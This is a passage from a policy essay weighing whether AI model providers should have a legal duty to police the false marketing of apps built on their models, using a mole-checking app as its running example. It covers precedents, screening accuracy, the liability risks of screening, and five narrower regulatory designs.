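Liability based on knowledge is less certain. Ferguson cites a 1963 ruling against a clockmaker that had licensed its famous trademark to another firm. The clockmaker knew the firm was using the name to pass off other clocks as the clockmaker's, and did nothing. A model company might be in a similar position if it kept serving the mole app after a regulator had sent it the app's slogan and explained that the app maker had no evidence.

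The model company could reasonably reply that the trademark itself misled the clock buyers, whereas the app's buyers read a slogan that the model had no part in. No court appears to have decided whether supplying the technology inside a falsely advertised product is enough for liability. The FTC's reasoning in Rytr is not a court ruling, so a later commission could take a broader view. State attorneys general can already apply their own laws.

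### The case for a duty

*Gatekeepers* (1986), by the law professor Reinier Kraakman, is an influential account of when the law should make one business police another. A gatekeeper is someone who can stop wrongdoing by refusing to cooperate, such as an accountant who won't approve false accounts. Kraakman argued that a legal duty makes sense if ordinary penalties don't deter the wrongdoers and gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to act. Gatekeepers must also be able to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost and prevent it even when the wrongdoers can look for help elsewhere.

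Ordinary penalties are weak here. DLA Piper counted 13 FTC cases over false or unsupported AI claims between 2024 and May 2026, and seven of the latest eight were about marketing to businesses. At that rate, the FTC would need more than 35 years to bring cases against 200 sellers.

Many sellers can't pay for the harm they cause. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that people in this position have too little reason to prevent harm or to insure against it. An app maker with $20,000 can lose no more than $20,000, whether it injures one user or fifty. The FTC ran into this problem with FBA Machine, which allegedly defrauded consumers of more than $15 million by promising them income from online shops run with AI-powered software. According to DiResta, the proposed settlement includes a $15.7 million judgment, but the FTC agreed to suspend part of it because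 the defendants had limited ability to pay. A large model company is much more likely to have the money, and to still exist when an injured user wins in court.

A few model companies supply many apps. If one of them trains its model never to claim a medical licence, every app that uses the new version changes at once, whereas a licensing board has to find those apps one at a time.

Model companies also earn money from the apps, including when the mole app labels a melanoma benign. It seems fair to ask them to spend some of that money on preventing harm, but the amount can be tiny. With 4,000 subscribers, the mole app would bring in about $480,000 a year, and its developer would pay the model company about $1,080, or 0.2% of that revenue. At $200 an hour, the whole payment would cover just over five hours of expert review a year.

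Bad publicity gives model companies some reason to act voluntarily, as when OpenAI suspended the maker of the Kumma teddy bear. But publicity works only if someone finds out whose model an app uses, and the buyer of a mole-checking app usually doesn't know.

### The case against a duty

In March 2025, Google argued to the US government against making model developers responsible for how others use their models. It said a developer often "has little to no visibility or control" over that use, and that the businesses deploying a model "will often be best placed" to understand the risks, as quoted in EMEA Tribune's *Google calls for weakened copyright and export rules in AI policy proposal* (2025). Google's submission, *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), also recommended regulating specific applications and building on each sector's existing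 rules.

Google has an obvious interest in this argument, but the argument is largely right about advertising. A model company can receive every photograph that the mole app sends without ever seeing the app's slogan. The argument is less convincing for Google than for Anthropic, though, because Google also runs an app store and a very large advertising business. If the mole app used Google's model, Google might already have the app's store listing and advertisements.

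A paper from the think tank CERRE raises the same difficulty in Europe. Its author, Daniel Schnurr, writes that it may be "difficult, if not impossible" for a company with many customers to monitor every use of a general system. Even a company with few customers may see little of what they do with it. The AI Act does not appear to require a business that turns such a system into a high-risk one to tell the original provider. Schnurr also asks whether a provider that forbids high-risk uses must enforce the ban with technical safeguards. If the Commission answered yes, it would create something close to a policing duty without calling it one. (Apple and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the series, but CERRE states that they are not responsible for the paper's contents.)

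Judging an advertisement's claims is harder than finding the advertisement. Suppose the mole app's maker responded to an inquiry with a study of 300 biopsied moles. Someone at the model company would have to decide whether those moles resembled the ones users photograph, and whether the study had tested the current version of the app. Reviewing a legal app would require someone who knew the law in each state where it was sold. Employees without that expertise would be tempted to reject every medical and legal app, because people rarely blame a company for rejecting a useful app they never saw. Those rejections would most hurt people who can't get an appointment with a doctor or lawyer.

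Some of the rejected apps would compete with the model company's own products. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records to its chatbot, and it also sells ChatGPT for Healthcare to hospitals. Anthropic announced healthcare products the same month, and it also sells tools for legal and financial work. A model company could therefore have a commercial reason to find a rival's evidence inadequate, and a legal duty to police marketing would let it present the rejection as compliance. App makers would need a way to appeal to someone outside the company.

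Monitoring what apps send to a model would also reduce users' privacy. The mole app sends photographs of people's bodies, and users of a legal app may describe a crime or a divorce. Some businesses arrange for a model company not to keep this material, and a duty to monitor it would make such arrangements difficult. Checking advertisements avoids this problem because they are public.

Finally, the mole app's maker could avoid the system by downloading an open-weight model. Sellers with something to hide would have the strongest reason to do this, and they would escape any monitoring by the model company. This weakens the case for a duty but doesn't defeat it. An open-weight model may be worse at reading photographs, and a small business would have to run it or pay someone else to. A duty would probably stop some careless sellers but very few determined ones.

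### How often a flag would be right

A model company with thousands of customers would have to use software to choose which apps to review. If false advertising is uncommon, most of the apps it flags would be honest, even if the software is fairly accurate.

Suppose the company serves 10,000 apps, and 2% of them, or 200, make false claims. The software catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It therefore flags 180 of the 200 falsely marketed apps and 490 of the 9,800 honest ones. Only 27% of its 670 flags are right.

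More generally, if p is the share of apps with false claims, s the share of those that the software catches, and f the share of honest apps that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

The result depends heavily on p, which nobody knows. If 10% of the apps made false claims, two-thirds of the flags would be right.

If the company automatically suspended every app that the software flagged, it would suspend about 2.7 honest apps for each dishonest one. That would be worthwhile only if leaving a dishonest app on sale did more than 2.7 times as much harm as suspending an honest one. This could easily be true of melanoma checkers, where a wrong result can be fatal, but it is much less likely for an app that exaggerates how well it drafts complaint letters.

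The company could have people check the flags instead. Checking 670 flags at two hours each and $200 an hour would cost $268,000. Even if the reviewers made no mistakes, the company would spend almost $1,500 for each falsely marketed app it found, more than the mole app pays for the model in a year.

Two changes would make the flags more reliable:

| Screening method | False claims caught | Honest apps flagged | Share of flags that are right |
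|---|---|---|---|
| One check of all 10,000 apps | 180 of 200 | 490 | 27% |
| The same check, then a second one on the flagged apps | 162 of 200 | About 25 | 87% |
| One check of 500 high-stakes apps, 100 of them with false claims | 90 of 200 | 20 | 82% |

The second row assumes that the second check is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes. Another program reading the same advertisement would probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes, so the second check should use different evidence, such as the app maker's test results. In the third row, the company ignores half of the falsely marketed apps, but those are the ones least likely to injure anyone or cost them their savings. Concentrating on the more dangerous apps looks like the best way for a company with a limited budget to start.

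### Whether looking creates liability

A model company's lawyers might still advise against screening, because it would leave the company with a list of 670 suspicious customers that a plaintiff could use to argue the company knew about the deception. The FTC's remaining theory depends on what a supplier knows or has reason to know. Claims for aiding and abetting also depend on knowledge, and in *Garcia* the judge relied partly on allegations about Google's own research into its models' dangers.

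Rytr's case suggests that a company is fairly safe from liability if it doesn't look at how customers use its product. Rytr's own records showed that one subscriber had generated 83,000 reviews, but the FTC later decided that the complaint had failed to allege that Rytr knew, or had reason to know, of any deception.

Internet companies faced a similar problem in the 1990s. In 1991 a federal court held that CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory newsletter on its service, because CompuServe had not reviewed it. Four years later a New York court treated its rival Prodigy as the publisher of its users' posts, largely because Prodigy screened them. Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, partly so that websites could moderate posts without becoming responsible for everything they missed. That protection does not clearly cover a company that reviews a customer's advertisement and keeps supplying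 the customer's product.

But knowledge alone is often not enough for liability. Ferguson cites a 2016 appeals court ruling on LeadClick, a marketing network whose affiliates advertised weight-loss products on fake news sites. Under that ruling, a company that knows about its affiliates' deception is liable if it takes part, or if it has the authority to control the deception and lets it continue. A model company that finds a false claim and promptly cuts off the app has not let the deception continue.

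The danger for a model company is finding a problem and doing nothing about it. It is unclear whether an unread flag from screening software that is right 27% of the time would give the company "reason to know" of the problem. A careful company would therefore screen only as many apps as its staff can follow up on. It should also be careful about advertising its screening, because "we vet every health app" is a factual claim that needs evidence.

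A duty to act on known violations gives model companies a reason to avoid learning about their customers. A legislature could remove much of this disincentive by providing that a company does not become liable for violations it misses just because it checks for them. The company would remain responsible if it confirmed that an app's claims were false and kept serving it.

### Five narrower designs

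A general duty to police marketing would require model companies to find advertisements and judge clinical or legal evidence, which are the tasks they are least equipped for. Narrower duties could use the information each company already has.

| Design | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on complaints | Staff to read and investigate them | Users don't know whose model the app runs on, or that a verdict was wrong |
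| Signed evidence statement | Little for an app maker that has already tested its app | The app maker can lie |
| Blocking credential claims in the model's output | Training and filtering, spread across all customers | Doesn't affect advertisements or open-weight models |
| App store checks | Reviewers' time | Doesn't reach apps sold on websites |
| Outside certification | Testing each app, and again after major changes | Small app makers may not be able to afford it |

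**Acting on complaints** is the cheapest option, and model companies already do it to some extent. It would work better if app makers had to name the model company somewhere in the app, though OpenAI's current restrictions on the use of its name may discourage this. Complaints are a poor way to detect missed cancers, since the user may not learn of the mistake for months. They are better for catching claims that lack evidence, because a consumer group can ask for the study behind "98% accurate" and report that it got no answer. Rivals could also file false complaints, so the model company should ask the app maker for a reply before suspending the app.

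A signed evidence statement would require an app maker to describe its tests before using a model for a high-stakes purpose. The mole app's maker would have to report how many biopsied moles it tested, which was zero. The model company would only have to check whether a study existed, not judge its quality. If the maker invented a study, the signed statement would be written evidence of dishonesty, which could help a user prove fraud and help the FTC obtain refunds. Publishing the statements would let doctors and competitors look for weaknesses.

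**Blocking credential claims** is practical for model companies because they can see the words their own systems generate. A company could train its model to deny holding a licence whenever a user sincerely asks, whatever the system prompt says. A crude filter would also block fiction and a clinic's chatbot that truthfully describes its human doctors. Even a perfect filter would not stop claims such as "as accurate as a dermatologist".

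**App stores** could check an app's marketing before the public sees it, because they receive the name, description and screenshots first, and they can remove an app whichever model it runs on. They may also earn much more from the app than the model company does. If a store took a 15% commission on the mole app's subscriptions, it would collect about $72,000 a year, compared with the model company's $1,080. Apple's review guidelines already require apps to disclose the data and methods behind accuracy claims about health measurements, and Apple warns that it will reject apps whose accuracy it can't validate. But DermaScan's listing advertises up to 98% accuracy without citing a study, which suggests that stores don't always insist on seeing the evidence.

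Outside certification has a useful precedent in pharmacy advertising. In 2011 Google agreed to forfeit $500 million over advertisements that helped Canadian pharmacies sell prescription drugs unlawfully to Americans. The Justice Department said Google had known for years that such imports were generally illegal. By 2011 Google had begun to require online pharmacies that advertised to Americans to hold certification from an outside body, so its staff could check the certifier's list instead of judging each pharmacy themselves.

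Pharmacies are easier to certify than AI doctors, because a certifier can look up a pharmacy's licence in a public register. To certify an app that checks moles, the certifier would need a secret set of photographs with known diagnoses. Collecting the photographs would be expensive, but the certifier could then test each app for a few dollars in model fees. App makers would probably pay for certification, which would give the certifier a reason to be lenient. Someone independent should therefore audit its decisions.

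Regulators already do some of this policing in medicine and investment advice. A store or model company could ask the maker of a diagnostic app for its FDA clearance or EU certificate, and the maker of an investment app for its registration as an adviser. Registration wouldn't show that the investment app gives good advice, but it would give users a regulator to complain to. Most states have no equivalent clearance or registration for legal apps.

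The mole app could pass most of these checks with small changes. Its maker could tell the model to deny being a doctor, and might lie about the app's tests. But the maker could not produce an FDA clearance or an EU certificate, because it has never applied for either. An app store that asked for them could keep the app off sale without judging its accuracy, and the maker could not get around the request by switching to an open-weight model.
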